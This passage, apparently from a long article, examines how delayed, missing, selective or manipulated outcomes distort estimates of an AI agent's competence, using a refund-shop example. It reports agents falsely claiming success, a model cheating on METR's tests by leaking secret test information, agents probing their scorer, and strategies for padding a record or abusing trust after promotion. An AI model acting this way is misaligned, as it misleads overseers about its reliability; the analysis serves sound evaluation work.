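- One accepted any edit that the agent reported as an improvement.
- One was a stronger language model that read the full files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of decorative edits.
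- One accepted an edit only if the simulator's count of signups went up.

The first two evaluators are "in-band" because they have access only to the agent's output, while the third is "out-of-band" because it checks the state of the world independently.

The main measure was the rate of false progress, the share of accepted edits that did not increase signups. It was 0.56 for the agent's own reports, 0.44 for the stronger model and 0 for the simulator. Park and Choi point out that the simulator's rate is zero by construction, because it accepts only edits that increase signups.

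The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles of the experiment, so an evaluator that trusted its claims accepted every edit, giving s = f = 1. No correction could recover the agent's competence from such a record. The stronger model accepted 63% of real improvements and 40% of the edits that didn't help, so s − f was about 0.23. Its verdicts therefore carried some information, but it also rejected more than a third of the real improvements.

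The model's mistakes were reasonable, since it had access to the page but not to users' reactions. For example, it accepted a new banner section with a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but signups fell by 23.

The false verdicts also affected the final product. All runs started from an average of 33.3 signups. With the self-reporting evaluator, large early improvements raised the average to a peak of 95.0, but it fell to 76.7 as later, harmful edits passed. Runs with the stronger model ended at 86.7, and runs with the simulator ended at 113.0. Telling the agent only whether its edit had passed, without the simulator's numbers, worked about as well, with an average of 110.0. This suggests that most of the benefit came from blocking bad edits rather than from the extra information.

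A control task tested whether the stronger model was simply a poor judge. Success meant meeting five visible requirements, such as an email field and exactly three steps. The stronger model's false-progress rate fell to 0, while the rate for the agent's own reports was still 0.50. So a judge's reliability can depend on whether it can see the relevant evidence. In a refund case, for example, a clerk can check the purchase date against the shop's policy, but can't tell from the file whether the customer really returned the goods.

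The study is small. Each evaluator had three runs of six cycles, with one agent model and one main task, so the stronger model's f of 0.40 comes from about ten edits. The size of the gap also depends on how much weight the researchers' simulator gives each feature of a page. In addition, they changed their definition of false progress after registering it. The registered definition counted only edits with exactly zero effect, and under it all three evaluators score 0, because every unhelpful edit that the in-band evaluators accepted did harm. The new definition is more sensible, but the change makes the preregistration weaker evidence.

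The simulator isn't a perfect source of truth either. When the agent removed a step that verified users' email addresses, signups rose by 7. The stronger model rejected the edit because it would inflate the count with unverified users. The experiment recorded this as a false rejection, though a real business might well agree with the model.

### How confident agents are in failed work

Larger studies find the same tendency in other tasks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight AI models. A database showed whether each agent had done what the customer needed. In the 1,730 conversations where the agent hadn't, Advani counted how often its last message claimed success anyway, for instance by announcing a refund that hadn't been issued.

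If a shop took the agent's closing message as its verdict, this share would be f. It was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail, but only 3% for telecom. The simulated customer could check the result independently in the telecom tasks, which may be why false claims were rare there, but Advani doesn't claim to have shown the cause because only one domain allowed such checks. The share also varied between models, from 13% to 79%, so a shop couldn't use one model's f for another.

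These figures depend on searching the closing messages for typical phrases, a method that agreed with human labels in 91.5% of a sample of 200. About a fifth of the failures were too ambiguous to classify. Having another model judge the conversations helped little, partly because confident closing language also swayed those judgments.

Agents are also overconfident when asked for a probability. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct, without being able to run the tests.

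| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated correct solutions from incorrect ones. Given a randomly chosen correct solution and a randomly chosen incorrect one, the reviewer would rate the correct one higher between 51% and 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a more serious problem than uniform overconfidence, which could easily be fixed by subtracting a fixed amount from every estimate.

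Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, lowered its confidence. If a system treated any estimate of 0.7 or more as a confirmation, the ordinary review would confirm 72% of failed solutions, averaged over the three models, and the bug search would confirm 45%.

However, a lower f isn't enough if s falls with it. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug hunt reduced the estimates by about the same amount for correct solutions as for incorrect ones (11 and 12 points), so it lowered the reviewer's confidence without making it better at telling them apart. The other two models' estimates fell more for incorrect solutions, as a better validator's would. Those differences weren't statistically significant, and with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the study was too small to establish whether they were real.

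### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of not knowing f

An evaluation from June 2026 illustrates how far false confirmations can move a published estimate of competence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of automatically scored software tasks.

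The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In some submissions, it hid code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

A cheating run can pass the automatic scoring without showing that the model can do the task, so it is a false confirmation unless someone catches it. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

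| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though both come from the same runs of the same model. Discarding the doubtful runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. That method also still counts a run as a success if METR missed the cheating.

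METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. To judge whether the model was dangerously capable, it turned instead to other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

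## Late, revised and missing outcomes

METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR handled runs whose results it couldn't trust. The refund shop has a similar choice about decisions whose verdicts haven't arrived. It can leave them out, count them as successes, or estimate how they will turn out. How much the choice matters depends on why the verdicts are late.

Suppose the agent decides ten requests a day, and each verdict arrives after a random delay that averages 30 days, for good and bad decisions alike. The verdicts that have arrived are then a random sample of all of them, so on average 90% are successes, which is the correct rate. The delays only make the shop wait longer for its 100 outcomes, until around day 28 instead of day 10.

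Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, reach the same conclusion for models that classify a stream of incoming cases. If the delay depends on neither the true answer nor the model, the estimate only lags. The lag does little harm while the agent stays the same, but if the agent is getting worse, the shop's estimate still reflects how well it worked some weeks ago.

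### When failures take longer to surface

Delay often does depend on the outcome. A customer who receives a correct refund may confirm it within minutes, while a fraudulent claim may go unnoticed until someone counts the returned stock. Suppose the shop learns of every success at once, but failures surface after an exponential delay averaging 30 days. (With an exponential delay, a hidden failure has the same chance of surfacing tomorrow however long it has been hidden.)

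A failure from a days ago has surfaced with probability 1 − e^(−a/30). Since the agent's decisions are spread evenly over time, their ages on day t run from 0 to t. Averaging over those ages gives the share of failures that the shop can see:

v(t) = 1 − (30/t) × (1 − e^(−t/30)).

On day 30 this is 0.37. By then the agent has made 300 decisions, 270 of them right and 30 wrong. The shop knows about all 270 successes but only 11 of the failures, so its observed success rate is 270/281, or 0.96. By day 90 the rate has fallen to 0.93, and the truth is still 0.90. The last column below is the chance that the agent would pass its review if the shop had exactly 100 verdicts on that day:

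| Day | Share of failures visible | Observed success rate | Chance of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 0.984 | 98% |
| 30 | 37% | 0.961 | 64% |
| 90 | 68% | 0.929 | 16% |
| 180 | 83% | 0.915 | 7% |
| 365 | 92% | 0.907 | 4% |

With perfect, immediate feedback, the chance was about 2%. Time helps here, unlike with the careless clerk, but only slowly, because the newest decisions always include failures that nobody has noticed yet.

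A system that forgets old outcomes doesn't get even this benefit. If the shop judged the agent on its last 100 decisions, the window would cover ten days. Only 15% of the failures in it would be visible at any time, so the observed rate would stay at about 0.98 indefinitely. Most failures (72%) would surface only after their decisions had left the window.

In this simplified example, the shop could work out that every pending decision is a failure if it hears about every success at once. Real confirmations are less reliable. Many satisfied customers never write in, so the shop may hear only about failures and has to decide how to count the decisions it hears nothing about.

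If silence counts as success, every hidden failure is a false confirmation, and the formula for the observed success rate applies with s = 1 and f = 1 − v(t). On day 30, f is 0.63, slightly worse than the 0.60 of the clerk who confirmed 60% of wrong decisions. The observed rate is 0.963, hardly different from 0.961. But the shop now has no pending outcomes, because it records every decision as a success as soon as the agent makes it. The agent therefore qualifies for its review on day 10, when it has about a 98% chance of passing. The record does not distinguish successes that customers confirmed from decisions that nobody has complained about so far.

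Software has the same problem with security flaws, because developers treat code as clean until someone finds a flaw in it. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022) describes the labelling errors as heavily skewed towards flawed code marked as clean. It also conjectures that undiscovered flaws are not spread randomly through the code. If so, a correction that assumes one fixed error rate is unlikely to work.

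### Waiting, weighting and modelling the delay

The simplest correction is a waiting window. The shop ignores each decision until it is, say, 90 days old, then counts it as a failure if a complaint has arrived and as a success otherwise. With the 30-day average delay, 5% of failures are still hidden after 90 days, and the observed success rate is 0.905. The agent's chance of a wrong promotion is then about 3%. A 30-day window would leave 37% of failures hidden and raise that chance to about 24%.

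The window has to apply to failures as well as successes. If the shop counted complaints immediately but waited 90 days before counting silence as success, its record would contain only failures for the first three months.

Waiting delays the review from day 10 to day 100, and from then on the newest decision in the estimate is always three months old.

Researchers who predict software defects have used waiting windows for years. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes a study by Cabral and colleagues in which developers took between one day and more than 11 years to discover defects. The median was typically close to 90 days or lower, and Cabral and colleagues recommended waiting 90 days as a compromise between correct labels and fresh ones. If the median is 90 days, half the failures are still undiscovered when the window closes. The refund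 agent would then have an observed success rate of exactly 0.95, which is its promotion threshold, and about a 44% chance of passing.

A verdict should therefore remain open to revision after the waiting period ends. *IRJIT* (2022), which presents a method for predicting which code changes will cause defects, describes labeling a change as defective if someone finds a defect during the waiting period, and as clean if nobody has found one by the end. A change labeled clean is relabeled if it later turns out to be faulty.

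#### Weighting by the chance that a verdict has arrived

Online advertisers want to know how often an ad leads to a purchase, called a conversion, but the purchase may come long after the click, and they can't always wait for it. Vernade, Cappé and Perchet (2017), in *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions*, cite data from the advertising company Criteo in which only 35% of conversions came within an hour and about 13% came from ads more than two weeks old.

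An advertiser hears about purchases but never receives a message that a customer has decided not to buy. If a system updates its estimate only when news arrives, then, as Vernade and colleagues point out, every arrival is a success and the average sticks at 1. (The refund shop that hears only complaints has the mirror image of this problem.)

Their solution is to count each action as a fraction of an outcome, equal to the probability that its news would have arrived by now. The shop can apply the same idea to its complaints. Let F(a) be the probability that a failure surfaces within a days. The estimated failure rate is

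complaints received so far / sum of F(a) over all decisions so far.

On day 30, the 300 decisions count as about 110 outcomes (300 × 0.37). The shop has received 11 complaints, so it estimates a failure rate of 11/110 and a competence of 0.90, which is correct. If customers can't complain after 60 days, a decision's weight stops rising at F(60), which is 0.86.

This makes the estimate noisier. On day 30, the shop learns about as much from the 300 decisions as it would from 100 decisions with immediate verdicts. That is still much better than using a 90-day window, which would have given the shop no information by then.

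The method also requires knowing F. Vernade and colleagues assume it is known, arguing that advertisers can learn it from historical data. A shop with a new agent has no such history, and its early complaints understate the typical delay because they come only from failures that surfaced quickly. By day 30, the complaints received so far took 8.5 days on average, though the true average is 30. If the shop used 8.5 days in the formula, the correction itself would be biased, and the competence estimate would be 0.95.

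Even a long history of delays may not predict later delays or delays in another setting. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have a long tail and can change over time.

#### Survival models

Survival analysis was developed for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end, so researchers know only that those patients survived longer than they were observed. Similarly, when a refund decision has drawn no feedback, we know only that any feedback will take longer than the time elapsed so far. Chapelle (2014) applied this idea to advertising in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, jointly estimating whether a click will ever lead to a purchase and, if so, how long the purchase will take.

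For the refund shop, let p be the agent's competence and m the average delay before a failure surfaces. A complaint that arrives after d days contributes

(1 − p) × (1/m) × e^(−d/m),

the probability of a failure times the density of that delay. A decision that has been silent for a days contributes

p + (1 − p) × e^(−a/m),

because it may be right, or it may be wrong with the complaint still to come. The shop multiplies these terms over all its decisions and picks the p and m that make the product largest. Unlike the simple average of 8.5 days, this calculation allows for the slow failures that haven't surfaced.

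The second expression also shows how strongly silence suggests that a decision was right. With p = 0.9 and m = 30, a decision has a 10% chance of being wrong when the agent makes it. After 30 days without a report the chance falls to 3.9%, and after 90 days to 0.55%. Chapelle's model similarly treats an old click with no conversion as a negative and gives less weight to one that is too recent to judge.

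With little data, however, the model can't distinguish rare failures from slow ones. A 73% agent whose failures take 100 days on average to surface would also have produced about 11 complaints by day 30. Only their average delay would differ, at 9.5 days instead of 8.5, and 11 complaints are far too few to reveal that difference. The model also can't detect failures that never surface. If nobody ever notices that a customer wasn't entitled to a refund, the decision will always look like a success.

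#### Filling in provisional values

Prati and de Faria give each pending case a provisional value based on the classifier's confidence. When the true label arrives, the system subtracts the stored value and adds the true one. The method works if the provisional values are right on average, but the system learns how to set them from the labels that have already arrived. If labels for failures arrive later than labels for successes, the early labels are too favourable, and this makes the provisional values too favourable as well.

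Their simulations show that the correction can even introduce an error. They made positive cases wait 60 steps on average for a label and negative cases only 5, and measured recall, the share of positive cases that the classifier catches. Simply ignoring the pending cases gave almost the right answer, with an average error of 0.003 over 200 runs. Filling them in raised the error to 0.055. Recall compares positive cases only with each other, and they all face the same distribution of delays, so there was hardly any bias to correct. (In a single run of a similar simulation, recall on the labelled cases was 0.859 against a true 0.711. Prati and de Faria attribute this gap to the delay, but the 200-run average suggests that much of it was chance.)

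The refund shop can't expect to be as lucky, because the delay in its feedback depends on whether the agent was right, which is what the shop is trying to measure.

### Verdicts that arrive out of order or on the wrong action

A provisional verdict can permanently bias an estimate if the system adds the corrected verdict without removing the provisional one. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes advertising systems that immediately record a click as "no purchase" and insert a duplicate marked "purchase" if one follows. If the refund shop also inserted duplicates and counted both records, every wrong decision would appear once as a success and once as a failure. After 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, it would have counted 1,000 successes and 100 failures. The observed rate would be 0.909, and waiting longer would not bring it down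 to 0.90.

Repeated messages also distort the counts. One bad refund can lead to a customer's complaint, a dispute from the bank and a correction by the accountant, which a naive system would count as three failures. The payment software might also send the same confirmation twice after a lost connection. The shop can guard against both problems by giving each decision its own number and keeping one current verdict per number.

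Early confirmations may also cover less than they seem to. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that orders groceries and puts the delivery in its owner's calendar. Every call to the shop's software returned a success code, but the agent had left out the delivery slot, and the software had set the date to the same day. The codes confirmed only that the software had accepted the order, so a system that recorded the outcome at that point would have counted it as a success.

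The order in which verdicts arrive does not affect the final Beta estimate, because the shop only adds up counts. But it can determine whether the agent is promoted, because the shop promotes it when the estimate crosses the threshold. Suppose 180 successes arrive on Monday and 20 failures arrive on Friday of the same week. On Monday the mean is 181/182, or 0.995, and the shop promotes the agent. By Friday the mean has fallen to 181/202, or 0.896.

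A system that gives older outcomes less weight must date a late outcome by either the decision or the outcome's arrival. With the forgetting factor of 0.99 from Nipu and colleagues' design, a failure that surfaces 300 decisions late has a weight of only 0.05 if the system uses the date of the decision. If it uses the date of arrival, the failure gets full weight, but the estimate then combines recent successes with older failures, which is reasonable only while the agent and its workload stay the same.

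When the agent changes, late verdicts apply to an earlier version of it. *When Does Oversampling Help* (2026), a study of learning from data streams, uses a queue that stores each pending case with the prediction made when the case arrived. When the label arrives, it is used to score that original prediction, even if the model has since learned a great deal.

Suppose the shop replaces its agent's model on day 30 with one that is right 97% of the time, and starts a new record. In the next 30 days the new version makes 300 decisions, of which 291 are right and 9 wrong. About 3 of those failures surface in that time, along with 12 failures by the old version. If the shop attributes the old failures to the new version, its observed success rate is 291/306, or 0.95. If it attributes them correctly, the rate is 291/294, or 0.99, which is still above the true 0.97 because the record omits the new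 version's failures that have not surfaced.

Finding the action that caused a failure can itself be difficult. For a security flaw in software, researchers usually identify the change that fixed it, then trace the repaired lines back through the project's history to the change that introduced it. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One Strategy Does Not Fit All*, compared common methods for both steps on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Two automated methods for finding fixes used the same information but had only 16 fixes in common. One found 113 fixes that no other method found, and the other found 145 such fixes. Two methods of tracing the history also led to different changes for one flaw from 2024. One checked only the previous revision of the affected lines, while the other went further back. A developer or agent that only edited code that was already faulty could therefore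 be blamed for the flaw.

Tran and colleagues also cite figures on how fast the number of suspect changes is growing. The code-hosting site GitHub recorded a billion changes in 2025, and by April 2026 it was processing 275 million a week.

Misattribution makes agents look more alike in competence. If a shop has two equally busy agents, one right 90% of the time and the other 97%, and attributes 30% of each agent's failures to the other, their observed success rates will be 0.921 and 0.949. The better agent falls just short of the 0.95 threshold because of the other agent's mistakes.

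### Using the end of a task to judge later steps

An agent that navigates a website may take dozens of steps, and the outcome is often clear only after the last one. That is too late to stop a wrong step in the same task, but it can help with similar steps later. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system on this idea in *Critic Experience Bank*.

Before each step, a language model acting as critic estimates the probability that the step will advance the task. After the task ends, a second language model call labels each step productive or unproductive based on the whole sequence, by majority vote over five readings. The system stores the label with the situation, the action, what happened next and the critic's original estimate. When the agent proposes a new step, the system shows the critic the two most similar productive steps and the two most similar unproductive ones from storage.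 The critic is never retrained, but it can compare its original estimates for similar steps with the labels those steps later received.

Zeng and colleagues tested this with three language models on four benchmarks of web, phone and command-line tasks. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the critic's confidence and the actual success rate at that level of confidence. Their system had the lowest error, or tied for it, in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. It reduced the error by up to 53.8% compared with the best alternative that also needed no training.

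To find out how much the hindsight labels cost in accuracy, they also built a bank with the benchmarks' own step labels. The critic was GPT-5.4:

| Benchmark | Calibration error without a bank | With hindsight labels | With the benchmark's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web (recorded web tasks) | 0.318 | 0.176 | 0.169 |
| AMEX (phone apps) | 0.229 | 0.183 | 0.154 |

The hindsight labels achieved 95% of the possible improvement on the web tasks and 61% on the phone tasks. But the same model served as agent, critic and labeller, so if the agent made a mistake that the model can't detect, the critic and labeller could both miss it.

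In another of their tests, the critic saw only productive examples from the bank. Its error on the web tasks rose from 0.176 to 0.241, which erased almost half of the benefit. Labels in these experiments were ready as soon as a task ended. In a business where failures take weeks to surface, the bank would first fill with apparent successes, and the critic's early estimates would probably be too optimistic.

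Better confidence scores also don't make the agent reliable. In the recorded web tasks, 19.4% of the proposed steps were correct. After setting aside the half with the lowest confidence scores from the critic, 28.8% of the remaining steps were correct, compared with 23.4% for the best alternative. In a simulation where a perfect reviewer corrected the three lowest-scored steps of each task, the agent completed 23.7% of the tasks, up from 2.1% with no corrections. It would have completed 34.9% if the steps had been chosen with perfect knowledge of the errors. The simulation replayed fixed sequences, so it didn't account for how a correction would change later steps.

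A simpler approach is to label every step with the final outcome of its task. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure*, used this approach to train agents to state their chance of eventual success at each step. On recorded tasks, the trained agents gave higher confidence to a step from a successful attempt than to one from a failed attempt 68% to 85% of the time, depending on the environment. Untrained agents were close to guessing. But in two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step's position and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained agents. These labels suit forecasts of whether a task will succeed, but they are less suited to recording competence at individual steps, because every good step in a failed attempt counts as a failure.

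### How promotion multiplies unseen failures

The agent can work much faster once nobody has to review each decision. Suppose promotion raises its load from 10 decisions a day to 100, and failures still take 30 days on average to surface.

At 10 decisions a day, the shop has an even chance of seeing a first failure within about 7 days, by which time the agent has made 67 decisions, 7 of them wrong. At 100 a day, the shop typically sees the first failure after 2 days, but by then the agent has made about 200 decisions, 20 of them wrong, or about three times as many errors as at the slower rate.

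A single failure wouldn't justify demotion, since an excellent agent also makes mistakes. Suppose the shop starts a fresh record at promotion and demotes the agent when its observed success rate falls below 0.95. On average that happens on day 44, whatever the volume, because the share of failures that have surfaced depends only on time. By then the slow agent has made 44 wrong decisions and the fast one 440. More than half of these are still hidden, so failures will keep surfacing for months after the demotion.

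A shop could reduce the damage by making the promotion provisional until slow failures have had time to surface.

### Verdicts that never arrive

Some verdicts are missing because the shop's earlier estimate of an agent determines what evidence it can collect next. Clerks no longer judge every decision a promoted agent makes. An agent that the shop holds back doesn't act, so there is no outcome to judge.

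Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, following 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A court that wants to predict which defendants will miss their trial can learn only from those whom judges released, because defendants held in jail cannot miss it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the examples of hiring and lending, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan.

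Suppose 80% of refund requests are easy, and an agent gets 97.5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right, or 90% of all requests. If a clerk keeps all the hard requests, the agent's observed success rate is 97.5%, and the shop promotes it to handle everything. That estimate was accurate for the easy requests but too high for the full set, even though every verdict was correct and on time.

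The shop can correct for this if the clerk lets the agent handle a random tenth of the hard requests. Out of 1,000 requests, the agent then gets 780 of the 800 easy ones right and 12 of the 20 hard ones it handles. Each hard decision stands for ten, so the corrected rate is (780 + 120)/1,000, or 0.90. This method, called inverse probability weighting, divides each verdict by the chance that the shop would see it. The estimate is fragile because one lucky guess among the 20 hard requests raises it by a percentage point.

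The correction rests on two assumptions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states for both algorithms and human decision-makers. Every kind of case must have some chance of being observed ("overlap"), and among cases that look the same in the data, the choice of which ones to observe must be unrelated to their outcomes ("missing at random"). A clerk who keeps a request because the customer sounded nervous on the phone violates the second assumption, since the shop's data doesn't include the customer's voice. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) models such unrecorded features, along with who decided each case. If requests reach clerks at random, a shop can at least compare the cases of a clerk who passes on many requests with those of a clerk who passes on few.

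Prati and de Faria used a stream of real credit card transactions to test how large the error can be. They simulated a bank that always learned the truth about transactions its model let through, but only about 10% of those it flagged as fraud. The bank therefore knew about every fraud the model missed and few of those it caught. Recall calculated from the known cases alone was 0.42 too low. Filling in the unknown cases with calibrated estimates reduced the error to 0.01, but the error rose to 0.14 when they also delayed the labels. Inverse weighting stayed within 0.005 of the correct recall even with delays, but it used the exact probability of each check, which they knew only because they had simulated the checks.

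#### Apple tasting

Learning theorists call this situation "apple tasting", because someone has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. In the formal version, which *Apple Tasting* (2023) analyses, a learner labels each case 0 or 1 and receives the true answer only when it chose 1. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) gives spam filters as a common example. Users notice spam that reaches the inbox, but few check the spam folder for real messages.

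The choice that produces feedback determines which mistakes persist. If the shop gets verdicts only on decisions it sends to a clerk, it will keep sending an underrated agent's decisions there and can correct its estimate from the verdicts, but it gets no verdicts on an overrated agent that acts without the clerk. If verdicts come only when the agent acts, the shop soon learns that it has overrated an agent, but gets no evidence about an underrated one that it doesn't allow to act. Even with perfect feedback, a good agent sometimes fails the shop's review, and if it never acts again, the shop will never find out that the review was wrong.

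The theory shows that a learner can overcome this by sometimes choosing the option that gives feedback even when it expects the other to be right. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that if a learner can master a class of problems in the easiest standard setting, with full feedback, then a learner that makes no random choices can master it with apple-tasting feedback. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner also chooses the order of the cases. "Mastering" here means that mistakes become rare relative to the number of cases. The learner can still make some mistakes, which may be acceptable for small refunds but not for an action that can do irreversible harm. For unsupervised work, the equivalent of tasting is to audit decisions the shop would otherwise have trusted.

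D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, asks how to evaluate unproven AI in areas where people currently trust only humans to decide. For an agent that the shop has held back, a cheaper option is to let it propose a decision on every request while a clerk makes the real one. When the two agree, the eventual outcome tests the agent as well as the clerk. When the agent would have paid and the clerk refused, the shop never learns what would have happened if it had paid. These requests include many of the cases in which the agent might be better than the clerk or much worse.

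## Deliberate manipulation of the record

Most of the faults so far have been accidents. But a record that determines an agent's autonomy is worth influencing, and several parties can do so just by taking part in the process:

| Party | What it gains from a wrong estimate | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | More autonomy, or a higher reward in training | Which tasks it takes on, how it explains its decisions, and any evidence it produces itself |
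| The agent's owner | More business | The mix of tasks, ratings from friendly accounts, and the name the agent works under |
| A rival | The business that the agent loses | Complaints and ratings |
| A user | For example, a refund they weren't owed | Their own verdict on the outcome |
| Whoever controls a compromised tool | Influence over an important action | The results that the tool returns to the agent or the validator |

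The agent doesn't need to intend any of this, since training on a score favours whatever behaviour raises it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a METR report from August 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July seemed mainly motivated by understanding how their evaluation's scorer worked.

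### Padding the record with easy tasks

The agent's record looked too good when a clerk kept all the hard requests, and the agent or its owner can create the same effect on purpose. Suppose the agent is now right on 99% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. About 77% of the shop's requests are easy, so the agent is right on 90% overall. If the share of easy requests in its record rises to 90%, its expected success rate becomes

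0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951.

This is just above the promotion threshold, and the agent now has about a 45% chance of passing its review at 100 outcomes. It had the same chance with the clerk who confirmed 60% of wrong decisions, but here nobody has made a mistake. Once promoted, the agent faces the ordinary mix again and gets about 100 of every 1,000 decisions wrong, about twice the rate in its record.

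An owner who wanted this result by adding easy requests would need about 1,300 of them for every 1,000 ordinary ones. Avoiding hard requests takes less work, because the agent would only have to hand over about 145 of the 231 hard ones in every 1,000 ordinary requests. Each handover could look like sensible caution, so a shop that lets its agent choose when to ask for help should also record which requests the agent hands over.

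Scoring each class of task separately removes the effect. The agent then has an expected score of 0.99 on easy requests and 0.60 on hard ones, and extra easy requests don't change the second figure. With 100 outcomes in each class, it would pass the review for easy requests 99.7% of the time and the one for hard requests almost never. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) uses separate scores in a simulated job market, where language-model agents bid for work and each agent has a public reputation for each type of task.

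If the shop wants a single number, it can weight the two scores by the usual mix of requests, which gives 0.90 no matter how many easy requests the agent has handled. If it instead pools all tasks into one score and gives easy ones less weight, as SAFEFLOW does for operations on less sensitive information, the agent can still pad the score but needs more easy tasks to do so.

Separate scores take longer to build. At ten requests a day, the shop would need about 43 days to collect 100 outcomes on hard requests. The classes also have to be narrow, because an agent can still pad its record within a class that contains both easier and harder cases. If the agent decides which requests count as hard, it can put the ones it is likely to fail into a class where failures count less against it.

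### Good conduct followed by abuse

The sellers of the fake painting on eBay had earned some of their good ratings through honest sales. A plain Beta estimate is vulnerable to this strategy because every old success protects the score permanently. After 1,000 successes, an agent has a mean of 1001/1002, or 0.999. If it then fails every time, its mean after k failures is

1001 / (1002 + k).

The mean is still 0.9506 after 51 failures and first falls below 0.95 at the 52nd. If the agent instead drops from perfect work to only 90% accuracy, the expected mean stays above 0.95 for about 980 more decisions, about 98 of which are wrong.

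Discounting old outcomes with a forgetting factor shortens this period. With a factor of 0.98, a long run of successes adds up to a count of only 50, since 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … = 50. The starting counts have almost vanished by then, and the mean is practically 1. Each failure multiplies the mean by 0.98, so three in a row bring it to 0.941, below the threshold. Chiu and colleagues' formula discounts the evidence but keeps the starting counts whole, so with the shop's Beta(1,1) start, the score would fall below 0.95 at the second failure. The agent that drops to 90% would cross the threshold after about 35 decisions instead of 980, with three or four errors.

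Forgetting old outcomes leaves the system with fewer effective observations. However long the agent works, the beta curve is never narrower than it would be after 50 outcomes, and the score fluctuates about as much as a plain average over 99 outcomes. An agent with a constant accuracy of 97% would therefore have a score below 0.95 about 13% of the time by chance. With plain counts, the chance of this after 1,000 outcomes is less than one in a thousand. Faster forgetting makes this worse. With the factor of 0.85 that Chiu and colleagues used in one simulation, the evidence never adds up to more than seven outcomes.

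Forgetting also helps an agent recover its score after abuse. After ten failures in a row, 65 successes bring the discounted score back to 0.95. With plain counts, a new agent that started with ten failures would need 208 successes to reach 0.95. If an agent spread its abuse out, deliberately failing once in every 26 decisions and succeeding at the rest, its discounted score would never fall below 0.95.

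No forgetting factor helps if the abuse depends on conditions that haven't yet occurred. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies compromised tools that behave normally while an agent tries them out, then do harm only when the agent's final action meets a hidden condition. The earlier successes are real, but they aren't evidence of how the tool behaves under that condition.

Yan and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,970 such cases with matching safe versions. Their defence examines the proposed final action together with signs of inconsistency in the tool's earlier responses. The best version let through 4.2% of the harmful actions and blocked 5.0% of the safe ones. It scored 84.2 out of 100 on a combined measure that penalizes both errors, but only 56.9 on cases unlike its training data. The 84.2 is also uncertain, since scores on the five parts of the test data ranged from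 60.8 to 100. Simple searches for suspicious text and language models that judged the actions without special training both did badly.

### False ratings in bulk

A third party can add false verdicts without changing the agent's work. If an agent's true success rate is 90%, raising its score to 0.95 takes about one false success for every real outcome. With 90 real successes in 100 outcomes, it takes 118 false successes, and with 900 in 1,000 it takes 1,018.

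Lowering a score can take far fewer false reports than raising one. If a good agent has 970 successes in 1,000, a rival needs only 21 false failures to bring its score below 0.95. So few are enough because the agent starts close to the threshold and, at 0.95, one failure offsets 19 successes.

Forgetting makes both attacks easier because the newest ratings dominate the score. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, 35 false successes in a row lift a typical 90% agent past 0.95, and two false failures push a typical 97% agent below 0.95. A shop that discounts old ratings faster to catch abuse becomes more exposed to anyone who can send in several ratings at once.

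Counting only one rating per account limits manipulation if accounts are hard to get. But one person may run many software agents at once if identities are easy to get, as *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out. These agents can rate one another or create activity that looks like real business. Methods that limit the influence of a few extreme ratings can help, but they usually assume that most raters are honest, which can fail when one person owns most of the accounts.

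### Discarded identities
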